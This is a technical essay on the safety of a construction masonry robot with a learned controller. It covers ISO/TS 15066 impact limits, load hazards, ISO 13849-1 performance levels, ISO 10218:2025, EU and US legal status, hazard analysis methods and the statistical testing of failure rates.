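For the back, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values of 40 kg for *m*_H and 35 N/mm for *k*. At the free-impact limit of 420 N, the tissue stores 2.5 joules, the same energy the heavier block gains by falling one centimetre.

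The load enters through *m*_R. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the simple rule from ISO/TS 15066:

*m*_R = *M*/2 + *m*_L

where *M* is the mass of the robot's moving parts and *m*_L the mass of the load. The arm counts half and the load counts in full. If the masonry robot's arm weighs 60 kg, *m*_R is 55 kg with the heavier block and 47 kg with the lighter one. The formula then allows 0.47 m/s and 0.48 m/s against the mason's back. Choosing the lighter block gains almost nothing, because the arm behind it stays the same.

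At 0.47 m/s, the force peaks about 40 milliseconds after first touch, when the block has pressed 12 mm into the back. A robot that starts to brake only when it detects contact has little time to lower that peak, so the force of the blow depends largely on the speed before contact.

### A simulated blow from a concrete block

In *Safe Operations of Construction Robots on Human-Robot Collaborative Construction Sites*, Cheng, Liang and Dominguez (2024) simulated a robot, almost exactly the kind considered here, striking a worker with a 17 kg or 25 kg masonry block. They work at NIOSH, Stony Brook University and the safety-equipment maker Pilz. They presented the paper at a construction robotics conference in Lille, and the official US record lists it as not peer-reviewed.

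Construction Briefing's *How hard should construction robots be allowed to hit human workers?* reports that the researchers started from a limitation of sensors on open sites, where a robot may detect a worker but be unable to track that person continuously from every direction. A cap on collision energy would still protect the worker when detection fails. Breloff and colleagues explain that the researchers used a computer model because finding the limits by testing real people would be neither safe nor practical.

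The simulated worker is a 90.71 kg man on dry ground. In "struck and pushed", the block hits his upper arm from the side and shoves him away. In "struck and bent", it hits his back, and he folds forward at the waist while his legs stay in place. The model calculates the contact force and how far the body deforms in each case. Cheng and colleagues then looked for the highest speed that kept the force below 500 N on the back and 380 N on the upper arm.

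| Case | Force limit in the study | Speed, 17 kg block | Speed, 25 kg block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck and bent (back) | 500 N | 700 mm/s | 570 mm/s |
| Struck and pushed (upper arm) | 380 N | 760 mm/s | 680 mm/s |
| Back, rescaled to ISO/TS 15066 | 420 N | about 590 mm/s | about 480 mm/s |
| Upper arm, rescaled to ISO/TS 15066 | 300 N | about 600 mm/s | about 540 mm/s |

The lower two rows are a correction, not results of the study. The study's force limits are 19% and 27% higher than those in ISO/TS 15066, which ISO 10218-2:2025 has not raised. The study's limits are exactly double the 250 N and 190 N in BGIA's 2009 recommendation, which is probably where they come from. But BGIA had already set those values for impacts, so doubling them allows for the short contact time twice. ISO instead doubled BGIA's clamping values for the same regions, which are 210 N and 150 N. The correction assumes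 that force rises in proportion to speed, as it does with a linear spring. Under the 2009 recommendation itself, the study's speeds would have to be halved, to 350 and 285 mm/s for the back.

A second problem is that the model treats the block as a free mass, as if someone had thrown it. The gripper actually holds the block, so the arm, and sometimes a moving vehicle behind it, adds to the moving mass. The two-body formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters for a worker's back.

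| What strikes the back | Effective mass | Speed at 500 N | Speed at 420 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free 17 kg block | 17 kg | 0.77 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| Free 25 kg block | 25 kg | 0.68 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| 25 kg block on a 60 kg arm | 55 kg | 0.56 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Platform, arm and block driving together | 300 kg | 0.45 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Block that the motors keep at constant speed | no upper limit | 0.42 m/s | 0.35 m/s |

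At the study's speed of 570 mm/s, the arm with the heavier block would produce a force of about 510 N and the driving robot about 630 N, both above the limit of 420 N. The figure for the driving robot is probably an overestimate, because the arm's joints flex slightly and some of the platform's mass therefore doesn't contribute to the initial impact.

These figures leave out the motors, since the formula assumes that nothing pushes on either mass during the contact. But when the mason's back slows the block, an ordinary position controller pushes harder to return the block to its path. For the 55 kg case at 0.47 m/s, a steady 200 N push raises the peak force from 420 N to about 510 N. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which the motors push as hard as necessary to keep the speed constant.

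For a free block, the study's speeds for the back are somewhat lower than the formula's (0.70 against 0.77 m/s, and 0.57 against 0.68 m/s), apparently because its simulated worker was heavier or stiffer at the point of contact than the body in ISO/TS 15066. This difference partly offsets the omission of the arm, but only by accident. Construction Briefing reported 700 and 570 mm/s as speeds at which injury can be "adequately prevented". A site manager would do better to start below 0.5 m/s with the platform parked and below 0.4 m/s with it driving. Even those figures apply only to a blunt blow against the back of a person who is free to move.

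### Heads, corners and scaffolds

Both simulated impacts are to an upright man, but a mason spends much of the day bent over the wall, with their head near the height at which the block travels. ISO/TS 15066 has no free-impact value for the head, so none of the speeds in the tables apply to head impacts. DGUV expects the layout of the workplace to rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse, which is difficult when the robot and the mason are building the same wall.

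A force limit assumes that the contact is broad enough to keep the pressure down. On a small area, such as the corner of a concrete block, the permitted force is the pressure limit times the area. If a corner touches the mason's shoulder over 0.3 cm², a limit of 320 N/cm² for a free impact permits only 96 N, and the arm with the heavier block may move at about 110 mm/s. The skin wraps around the corner as it gives way, which spreads the load, so the permitted speed is somewhat higher, but still far below 570 mm/s.

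Clamping also lowers the allowed speeds. When a wall supports the body part, the body can't move away, and *μ* in the formula becomes the robot's whole effective mass. The speed limit for a back trapped against a wall is then 0.30 m/s instead of 0.47 m/s. For a trapped hand, with a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a short-term force limit of 280 N, it is 0.14 m/s. The arm must also reduce its force to the clamping limit within half a second, and a robot that only stops and holds its position may fail to do this.

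The simulation assumes dry ground, and Construction Briefing reports that the researchers left rain and mud for later work. Wet ground lengthens a vehicle's stopping distance and makes it harder for the worker to stay upright after a push.

The limits do little to prevent falls, so DGUV's separate requirement that the robot must not knock the operator over is needed. Consider a person of 90.71 kg, who weighs 890 N, with toes 12 cm in front of the centre of gravity. If the block pushes at a height of 1.3 m, a rough calculation gives a steady 82 N as enough to tip the person forward, which is less than half the clamping limit for the back. On level ground people take a step and recover, but at the edge of a scaffold there may be nowhere to step, so a push within the limits could be more dangerous there than a bruising blow on the ground.

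### Where the limits come from

The force and pressure limits have different origins. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, IFA first compiled its requirements in the German recommendation, and ISO/TS 15066 later standardised them. BGIA had taken its values from a literature survey and called them orientation values that later research might change.

The pressure limits come from an experiment that DGUV commissioned from the University of Mainz to map the human pain threshold. The researchers pressed a small angular plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people and recorded the pressure at which pressing became painful. The published limit for each point is the third quartile of those thresholds. If that term has its usual meaning, about three in four subjects had already begun to feel pain at the limit. The results raised the limits for the back, for example,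 from 70 N/cm² in the 2009 recommendation to current clamping values two to three times as high.

IFA derived the force limits from 180 publications, not from a comparable experiment. The limits are thresholds for injuries below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale of severity. The factor of two for free impact comes from two older papers, which give multipliers of at least two. DGUV considers both the forces and the factor conservative enough, but says further research is under way.

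Behrens and Elkmann reviewed more than 800 sources, found only a few usable studies of impacts, and concluded that limits for impacts could not come from published data. So they hit volunteers with a pendulum weighing between 2 and 20 kg, at speeds of up to 1.25 m/s, and raised the speed step by step until the blow hurt. In a smaller study, with groups of 14, four and three people, they continued until a bruise or swelling appeared, and left more than a week between blows.

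In their preliminary figures, a blunt impact began to hurt at about 210 N on the lower back and at 130 to 170 N on the upper arm, roughly half the ISO limits of 420 N and 300 N. Yet in one filmed test, a mass of 16.5 kg, nearly as heavy as the lighter block, struck a volunteer at 1 m/s with a peak force of 928 N, and the volunteer rated the pain at only 3 on a scale that usually runs to 10. One blow is weak evidence, but it suggests that a blunt impact somewhat above the limit is more likely to hurt or bruise than to break a bone. The tests also cast doubt on pain as an early warning of injury, because the pain thresholds turned out to be higher than the injury thresholds. Some of the injuries were visible only on an MRI scan.

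Critics disagree about whether the limits are too strict or too lenient. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speeds severely conservative. It objects, among other things, that half the arm's mass usually overstates the effective mass, which depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. This objection is strong for a light arm with an empty gripper but weaker when the load is heavy. If the masonry robot's arm contributed 10 kg instead of 30 kg, the permitted speed with the heavier block would rise only from 0.47 to 0.52 m/s.

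Another objection in the same paper is that the formula treats the collision as fully inelastic, as if robot and person stuck together. The derivation by Zanella and colleagues does not need that assumption. The force between two masses on a spring peaks at the moment of greatest compression, when both move at the same speed, even if they bounce apart afterwards. Real tissue absorbs some of the energy, though, so the formula probably still overstates the force a little.

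The criticism that the ISO limits are too high matters more for concrete. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites laboratory tests by Kirschner and colleagues in which the limits did not prevent skin damage from sharp or edged parts during clamping. In free impacts, critical skin injuries appeared only at speeds 5 to 20 times higher. The paper concludes that a robot that cannot distinguish clamping from free impact must always assume clamping. When working beside a half-built wall, the masonry robot can rarely confirm that the mason has room to recoil.

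ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to change in later editions, but the 2025 standard kept them. Designers who follow them are therefore using force limits taken from the literature and pressure limits based on pain, even though the edges of a carried load may cut at values within those limits.

### Dropped, swinging and tipping loads

None of the speed limits covers a block that the gripper releases. It lands with energy *mgh*, its mass times gravitational acceleration times the height of the fall. From 1.5 m, that is about 370 joules for the 25 kg block and 250 joules for the 17 kg block. The heaviest and fastest pendulum that Behrens and Elkmann used carried about 16 joules.

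A dropped block is most likely to land on a foot, and ISO/TS 15066 gives no limit for feet. BGIA allowed 160 N for an impact there, but both blocks weigh more than that at rest, so a fall from any height would exceed the limit. Safety boots give partial protection, because the toecap covers only the front of the foot and manufacturers test ordinary toecaps with a blow of 200 joules. The heavier block exceeds that energy when it falls from 0.8 m, and the lighter one when it falls from 1.2 m.

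Power and force limiting therefore can't make a falling block safe. The designer has to keep the robot from dropping the block, keep people out of the space below it, and have the robot carry it low. A fall from 30 cm gives the heavier block 74 joules of energy instead of 370.

Unlike spring-closed jaws, a suction gripper holds the block only for a while after the power fails. Its force is the pressure difference times the area of the pads. With 200 cm² of pads and a pressure half an atmosphere below the surrounding air, the force is about 1,000 N, four times the weight of the heavier block. Concrete is porous, so air leaks through it and the pressure difference shrinks once the pump fails. If the difference halves every five seconds, the block falls after about ten seconds. An arm that responds to the fault by standing still, the usual safe state, would hold the block in the air until it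 dropped. It would be safer to lower the block to the ground in that time, using simple software that does not depend on the learned controller.

The learned controller can also open a working gripper at the wrong moment. A fairly simple remedy is to let the jaws open only when a force sensor in the wrist shows that the wall is supporting the load's weight. This rule doesn't depend on camera images, and an engineer can specify and test it with classical methods.

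Some masonry machines hang the block from a hoist or a cable. After the arm stops, the block swings on by about *v*√(*L*/*g*), where *v* is the block's speed when the arm stops and *L* is the length of the cable. With a 1 m cable and a speed of 0.5 m/s, that is 16 cm, which the designer has to add to the stopping distance. The free-mass model of Cheng and colleagues fits this case fairly well, because the cable transmits little of the arm's mass in a short blow from the side.

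The load can also tip the whole robot. Suppose the platform weighs 215 kg and its centre of gravity is 0.55 m inside the line of the wheels, which gives it a holding moment of 1,160 newton metres. The 60 kg arm reaches over the wall with its centre 1 m beyond that line and the heavier block 2 m beyond it. Together they exert an opposing moment of 1,080 newton metres, so the robot only just stays upright. If the arm is moving outwards and brakes at 2 m/s², the inertia of the arm and the block, which are 1.2 m and 1.5 m above the ground, adds about 220 newton metres, and the wheels on the far side begin to lift. With the 17 kg block, the total under the same braking is 1,120 newton metres and the robot stays on its wheels. If the control software mistakes the heavier block for the lighter one, it could therefore brake at a rate that is safe for the lighter block but tips the robot and its load,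 300 kg in all, towards the mason.

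## From hazard to required reliability

The masonry robot can strike the mason, trap a hand, drop its block or tip over. Its maker has to decide which of these hazards to remove by design and which to control with a safety function. ISO 12100 sets out the procedure for that decision, and ISO 13849-1 gives a method for determining how reliable each safety function has to be.

### A risk assessment for the masonry robot

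A risk assessment begins with the limits of the machine, which cover its use, the space it moves in, its speed and its service life. These are harder to state for a learned controller than for a fixed program. ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery, compares two driverless factory trucks. One follows set routes, mostly away from people, so its maker can determine where it will meet them. The other works out its own route and speed and drives through areas where people work. Its maker can only set a boundary and cannot determine the truck's encounters with people inside it.

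The masonry robot resembles the truck that finds its own way. Its maker might write the limits like this, with invented distances:

| Limit | Fixed program | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Lays 17 kg and 25 kg blocks along programmed paths | Lays the same blocks along paths that the controller chooses |
| Space | A known path for each block | Any path within 3 m of the wall and no higher than 1.5 m |
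| Speed | Set for each movement | Anything up to 0.5 m/s, or 0.4 m/s while the platform drives |
| Service life | Brake wear follows from the program | Brake wear depends on how often the controller brakes |

Unless a separate function monitors speed and position, the controller can command any motion the motors can deliver, even if it exceeds a documented limit, so the engineer has to estimate the risk on that basis. If the arm can reach 1.5 m/s, the contact formula for the mason's back gives about 1,350 N with the heavier block, more than three times the limit for a free impact. ISO lists higher speed, harder acceleration, sudden changes of direction and driving without enough clearance as ways machine learning can add to the truck's collision risk, and all of these can occur with an arm too.

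ISO's example estimates only the risk of collision. An assessment of the masonry robot also needs to cover the dangers from its load and from having people clear faults.

| Hazardous event | Design measure | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block strikes the mason | Robot and mason work on opposite sides of the wall | Protective stop when a person comes near | A hand reaching over the wall |
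| Arm traps the mason | Half a metre of clearance to scaffold and pallets | The same stop, plus a force limit | Materials that someone leaves in the gap |
| Gripper drops the block | Spring-closed jaws and a low carry | Jaws open only when the wall bears the weight | A cracked block that falls apart |
| Robot tips over | Wide wheelbase and short reach | Limits on reach and braking for the weighed load | Soft ground |
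| Robot restarts during a repair | Jams that people can clear with the power off | Manual reset before any restart | People who skip the lockout |

The last column goes into the information for use, so the employer learns that someone has to check the ground and keep the gap by the scaffold clear. The designer also has to repeat the assessment after adding each measure, because a measure can create a new hazard. For example, braking hard to avoid the mason can make the gripper drop its block. If the designer softens the braking, the arm needs more distance to stop, so the protective stop has to begin earlier.

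### How reliable the stop must be

ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree, called the risk graph, for determining the required performance level of each safety function. The designer answers three questions about the situation without the safety function. The first is whether the possible injury is slight, meaning it normally heals, or serious, meaning it is permanent or fatal. The second is whether exposure to the hazard is rare and short, or frequent or long. The third is whether a person has a realistic chance of avoiding the harm.

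| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare and short | PL a | PL b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | PL b | PL c |
| Serious | Rare and short | PL c | PL d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | PL d | PL e |

The graph gives PL e for the function "stop before the block reaches a person". The injury is serious, since a 25 kg block can crush a hand or fracture a skull. Exposure is long, and the mason has hardly any chance of stepping aside because the block covers half a metre in a third of a second at 1.5 m/s.

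A milder judgement of exposure or avoidance lowers the required reliability by one level, and a milder judgement of severity lowers it by two. A maker therefore has a financial incentive to argue for milder judgements.

A maker could cap the speed at 0.25 m/s, which gives the mason two seconds to move half a metre, but this helps only if the mason notices the block, and this mason usually doesn't. Even a slow blow can do worse than bruise if the corner of a block strikes the mason or the block hits a hand on the wall. Low exposure is a better argument for a lower requirement. If the mason spreads mortar from the far side of the wall and enters the arm's reach only now and then, exposure may count as rare and short, and the requirement falls to PL d. The standard's rough guide for this is at most a twentieth of the operating time, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and no more than one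 entry every 15 minutes. This argument doesn't depend on the mason's attention, but it does require the site to keep to the layout, which a foreman in a hurry may not do.

ISO 13849-1 also lets a designer lower the required performance level by one if the designer can show that the hazardous event is improbable. A maker of conventional machines might cite years of records for a similar model, but no such records exist for a newly trained controller.

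Each level corresponds to a band of PFHd.

| Performance level | PFHd, per hour | Continuous running per dangerous failure | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years | 3 |

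A dangerous failure of the stop can injure someone only if the robot has to stop while the fault is still present. Suppose a simple circuit fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper edge of PL d, and only an inspection every three months would reveal the fault. The fault stays hidden for about 1,100 hours on average, so the circuit is out of order roughly a thousandth of the time. The fleet example assumed this value for *S*, the chance that the safeguard fails when the robot needs it.

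### From parts to a performance level

Under ISO 13849-1, designers calculate a circuit's PFHd from its structure and the quality of its parts, because checking the figure by observing the circuit would take 1,000 years.

The category describes the structure of the stop circuit. In categories B and 1, a single channel performs the stop, so one fault can disable it, although category 1 makes such a fault less likely by using parts with a proven record. Category 2 adds an automatic test at intervals, but a fault between two tests can still disable the stop. In category 3, no single fault can disable the stop, which usually means the circuit has two channels. A category 4 circuit also detects a single fault by the next time the stop is needed. Where it can't, the stop still works even if undetected faults accumulate.

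The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFd) describes the parts in one channel. For a contactor, it follows from the number of switching cycles after which a tenth of a sample has failed dangerously, called B10d:

MTTFd = B10d / (0.1 × *n*)

where *n* is the number of cycles per year. Suppose B10d is 1.3 million and the masonry robot cuts the power once a minute for 2,000 working hours, which makes 120,000 cycles a year. The MTTFd is then 108 years. The standard spreads this over every hour of the year, which gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or PL c. The learned controller affects this figure even though it is not part of the safety circuit. If it moves so erratically near the mason that the robot stops twice as often, the contactor lasts half as long.

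Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit detects by itself. A contactor can have an auxiliary contact that shows whether the main contacts have opened. If they have welded together, a second contactor in series still cuts the power, and the safety controller prevents the robot from restarting. ISO 13849-1 rates coverage of 99% or more as high.

Common-cause failure limits the benefit of the second contactor, because a voltage surge or water in the cabinet may disable both. A third contactor would hardly help against water. Under the standard, designers score their precautions, such as separate cable routes and surge protection, and a redundant circuit needs at least 65 points out of 100. For a circuit that passes, they can assume that about 2% of failures are common-cause. With good monitoring, these failures account for most of the circuit's remaining failure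 rate. Two contactors of the kind above would fail together at 2% of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is PL e. If the true share were 10%, the rate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the pair would drop to PL d.

### Adding up the chain

A stop needs a part that detects the danger, a part that evaluates the signal and a part that reacts. If any of them fails, the stop fails, so the designer adds their failure probabilities. Ding and colleagues quote the figures for the Siemens emergency stop:

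| Part of the chain | Hardware | PFHd, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button, two channels | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole function | | about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The sum is well inside PL e, but its digits are less precise than they look. ISO 13849-1 credits no channel with an MTTFd above 2,500 years, and 2% of the corresponding failure rate is 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is almost exactly the figure for detection, so it probably reflects a ceiling in the standard and not the behaviour of a real button. Ding and colleagues also give the result under IEC 62061, which is 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. The contactors come out five times worse there, apparently because that calculation assumes 10% common failures. Both methods still arrive at the top grade. (The paper uses the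 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. According to NSAI's *TC 128 Annual Report 2025*, from the Irish standards body, the 2023 edition became a harmonised standard in the EU in 2024, so a new robot needs a new calculation.)

The masonry robot can't rely on a button, because the mason would have to see the block coming. Replacing the button with a laser scanner that has a PFHd of 8 × 10⁻⁸ would raise the sum to about 8.6 × 10⁻⁸. The scanner would contribute 93% of that, so better contactors would be a waste of money. Although the sum would still be below 10⁻⁷, the function would not reach PL e, because a chain can't have a higher level than its weakest part and safety laser scanners generally reach only PL d. If the mason stays within reach all day and the risk graph gives PL e as the required level, the maker has to detect people another way or change the layout.

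The reaction part needs brakes as well as contactors, because gravity pulls the arm and its block down when the power goes off. The sum must therefore include the brakes' failure rate. A performance level rates only how rarely the stop fails, so a stop that always comes half a second too late to protect the mason can still be rated PL e.

### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

ISO 10218 specifies levels for the safety functions of industrial robots, so a robot maker doesn't have to derive them from scratch with a risk graph. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the standards committee, explains that the 2011 edition required PL d and category 3 for all safety functions. The 2025 edition of Part 2 largely replaces this rule with an annex that lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and assigns each a default level.

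| Safety function | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | PL c |
| Protective stop | The hazardous functions under the safeguard's control cease | PL d |
| Enabling function (a switch the operator holds) | Protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | The robot stays at or below 250 mm/s | PL d |

The emergency stop has a lower default level than the protective stop, which fits its role as a supplement. The designer may use the default or justify a different level with a more comprehensive risk assessment.

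The risk graph gave PL e for a mason who stays beside the arm, but the default for the masonry robot's protective stop is one level lower, PL d. A standard for one type of machine normally takes precedence over a general one, so a maker could adopt PL d and comply. That is defensible where people enter a robot's reach occasionally, as in most factory cells. For a mason within reach all day, the maker would do better to carry out the full assessment, since the default was hardly written for such a workplace.

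In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) explains that the revision generally aims to state explicitly the requirements that a careful reader could infer from the 2011 text. She chairs the working group behind the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. Part 1 used to require only a few safety functions and now requires more than 20. It also now has a requirement on lifting capability, which covers the forces on the arm as it swings a load. She knows of no accidents caused by the lack of this requirement, since a robot too weak for its load wouldn't work anyway.

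One difficult new requirement she cites matters for a robot on wheels. Makers must now explain how the robot's speed limit applies when an additional axis moves the whole base. Limiting only the arm's joints is not enough, because if the masonry robot's arm swings forward at 0.4 m/s while the platform drives forward at 0.4 m/s, the block travels at 0.8 m/s even though neither part has exceeded its own limit.

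The 2025 edition also sorts robots into two classes. Class I robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their controls usually have to meet PL b, according to IBF Solutions. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard specifies a test of the maximum force for this class. All other robots are Class II, including any arm that lifts 25 kg blocks.

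Besides the contact limits, Part 2 now includes the ISO/TS 15066 rules on hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard again eventually. Part 2 also incorporates guidance from two technical reports on end-effectors (the grippers and tools at the end of the arm) and loading by hand, as The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes. The revision also adds a normal stop, used for example at the end of a shift, which must not accidentally release the load. IBF Solutions hopes this will keep workers from using the emergency stop as an ordinary off switch.

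The cybersecurity requirements apply only where an attack could affect safety. In February 2026 the testing company SGS announced that Dobot's robot arms had met them. Its assessment included access control, protection of the configuration and secure software updates. If a robot has a learned controller, the trained model also needs protection, because anyone who replaces it changes every movement the robot makes.

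According to Nelson Shea, a robot application consists of the gripper, the intended use, the workpieces and the task program. In the masonry robot, the trained model serves as the task program, so retraining it changes the application and calls for a review of the risk assessment. She also points out that Part 2 applies to whoever performs the integration, so a building firm that buys and assembles an arm, a platform and a gripper has to meet the same requirements as a professional integrator.

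### Legal status in Europe and the United States

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218:2025 to the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026, making them harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. If a maker follows them, authorities presume that the robot meets the legal safety requirements the standards cover.

This presumption lasts about four and a half months. The list lapses on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive, and Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there is no transition period. Standards need a new listing under the Regulation. In April 2026 the Commission told the EU's machinery expert group that the first listing decision was still to come and had priority, according to the group's draft minutes, MEG (2026). A masonry robot that goes on sale in February 2027 would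 need that decision to get the same presumption. The Regulation also has special rules for machine learning in safety functions.

The American version of the standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which replaces the 2012 edition. A3 (2025), the robot industry's association, describes it as the national adoption of both ISO parts. According to The Robot Report (2025), Parts 1 and 2 were approved on 21 August 2025 and the complete document was released on 29 October. The American version adds a third part for companies that use robots, which ANSI says covers safe operation, risk assessment and the protection of staff. This part may be the most useful for the employer using the masonry robot, because most of the deaths and injuries in the records happened during use and repair.

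### Errors that PFHd leaves out

All the numbers in the chain describe parts breaking. They remain valid for a robot with a learned controller as long as the scanner, the safety controller and the contactors can stop the arm without the learned controller. The designer still has to choose the settings of these parts for the worst the learned controller can do, such as picking up the heavier block by mistake. Otherwise the arm may stop too late even if every part of the chain works.

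Once a trained model becomes part of the chain, the PFHd sum omits the model's errors, because no part has failed when the model makes one. Suppose a camera with a trained person detector replaces the scanner, and its electronics have a PFHd of 10⁻⁸. If the model overlooks one approach in 1,000 and the mason approaches five times an hour, the stop fails to respond 0.005 times an hour, which is 5,000 times the upper limit of PL d. Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the software that balances a humanoid robot, which also has no PFHd.

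ISO 13849-1 requires measures against systematic errors, but these rely on a complete specification, which a learned controller lacks. Engineers still have to find the situations in which a model that works as trained will do harm, and they use several methods of hazard analysis to do so.

In a **failure mode and effects analysis**, engineers go through a machine part by part and write down how each part can fail, what would happen and what would reveal the failure. For example, the force sensor in the masonry robot's wrist allows the jaws to open only when the wall bears the block's weight. If its signal sticks at zero, the jaws can open in mid-air and drop the block on someone's foot. The robot therefore checks the sensor after each pick-up, when it should show about 167 N or 245 N, depending on which of the two blocks the robot has lifted. If the sensor reads zero with a block in the jaws,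 the arm does not move. The check also identifies the block.

The method works less well when the part being analyzed is the learned controller. An analyst can easily write down the failure "commands a path through the mason" and its effect, but can enter little in the columns for cause, frequency and means of detection. This is enough to show that the robot needs an independent safeguard, but not to identify which scenes cause the error.

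**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from commands instead of parts. Engineers draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, including the people. They then check whether each command could be dangerous if it is given, withheld, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ended too soon or too late.

The command "resume work after a fault" is a good candidate, since most injuries in the fleet example came from faults that brought the mason over to the robot. Giving the command is dangerous while the mason has a hand in the gripper. If nobody gives it, a block may be left hanging over the wall, and someone may try to pull it free. The engineers then ask how someone could come to give the command at a dangerous moment. The mason might crouch behind the pallet to pick up a broken block, where the scanner can't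 detect him. A colleague sees a clear area on the tablet and presses "resume". The scanner, tablet and controller have worked as designed, so an analysis of failed parts would probably miss this accident. One possible rule is that the robot resumes only after the person who entered the area has confirmed leaving it and someone has pressed a button placed where the whole area is in view.

Analysts can use STPA to find such scenarios without knowing how the controller makes its decisions, which makes it attractive for learned software. STPA does not give the probability of these scenarios, and its results depend on what the analysts can imagine, so a team without a mason may never think of the pallet.

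**Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF)** comes from the car industry and is described in ISO 21448. It covers harm from foreseeable misuse and from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. The engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness. For the masonry robot, one might be low evening sun shining into the camera while a mason in a grey jacket stands in front of grey blocks. They can add such images to the training data, give the masons bright jackets, or forbid work when the sun is in the camera's view, which changes the limits of use in the risk assessment. Then they test the robot in that light.

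ISO 21448 classifies situations as known or unknown, and as safe or unsafe. The aim is to discover unknown situations and make the unsafe ones safe. The method's weak point is situations that are both unknown and unsafe. Trials on many sites will reduce their number, but nobody can count those that remain, so a claim that few enough remain needs statistical evidence. The standard applies to road vehicles, so a maker of building robots can borrow its method but can't claim conformity with it.

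### Machine learning within ISO 12100

ISO's 2021 technical report on machine learning concludes that the method of ISO 12100 can completely address the risks that artificial intelligence brings to machinery, provided the machine stays within the intended use and limits its maker specified.

Several of ISO's examples need no additional protection. A laser cutting machine learns how best to remove cut parts from a metal sheet and shares what it has learned with other machines of its type. Guards keep people away from the cutting table, so a poor removal method may jam the machine but won't hurt anyone. The truck that chooses its own route has no such guards. For it, ISO proposes sensors that detect people and slow, stop or redirect the truck; a detection field that adapts to the truck's speed and position; and a speed low enough for contact to do no harm.

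The same measures suit the masonry robot, though the last one works less well with a concrete block in the gripper than with a smooth truck bumper. Fencing the mason out would make the robot similar to the laser cutter, but it would also prevent him from spreading the mortar.

ISO's confident conclusion depends largely on what the report excludes. The report does not cover machine learning designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, or safety systems that themselves use artificial intelligence, such as safety sensors. ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses those safety systems. ISO's report therefore covers a learned controller that steers the masonry robot if conventional safety functions enforce the limits on speed and space, but it does not cover a trained person detector that triggers the protective stop.

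## Showing that dangerous failures are rare enough

Engineers can't calculate a trained model's error rate from component data, so they have to observe the model in operation and count its errors. If the model performs a safety function that requires PL d, they must use that count to show a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose several identical masonry robots run for a total of *T* hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur independently and at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*λT*). Even a robot with a high rate can get through a short trial by luck. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the trial must last long enough that a robot with a rate of exactly *p* would get through it only one time in 20:

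e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*

Showing that the dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, takes 3 million hours, or about 342 robot-years of continuous running. The fleet of 200 robots in the earlier example, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years. The same fleet would need 75 years to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of PL e.

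If one dangerous failure occurs, the required hours rise from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, so the maker needs another 1.7 million hours without a second failure. If the maker decides to extend the test only after the failure, an unsafe robot has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 8%.

The 95% means that an unsafe system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars. It does not mean that the robot is 95% likely to be safe.

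The bound also assumes that each hour is an independent test, but a robot that spends a week working on one long wall in steady light sees much the same scene throughout. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

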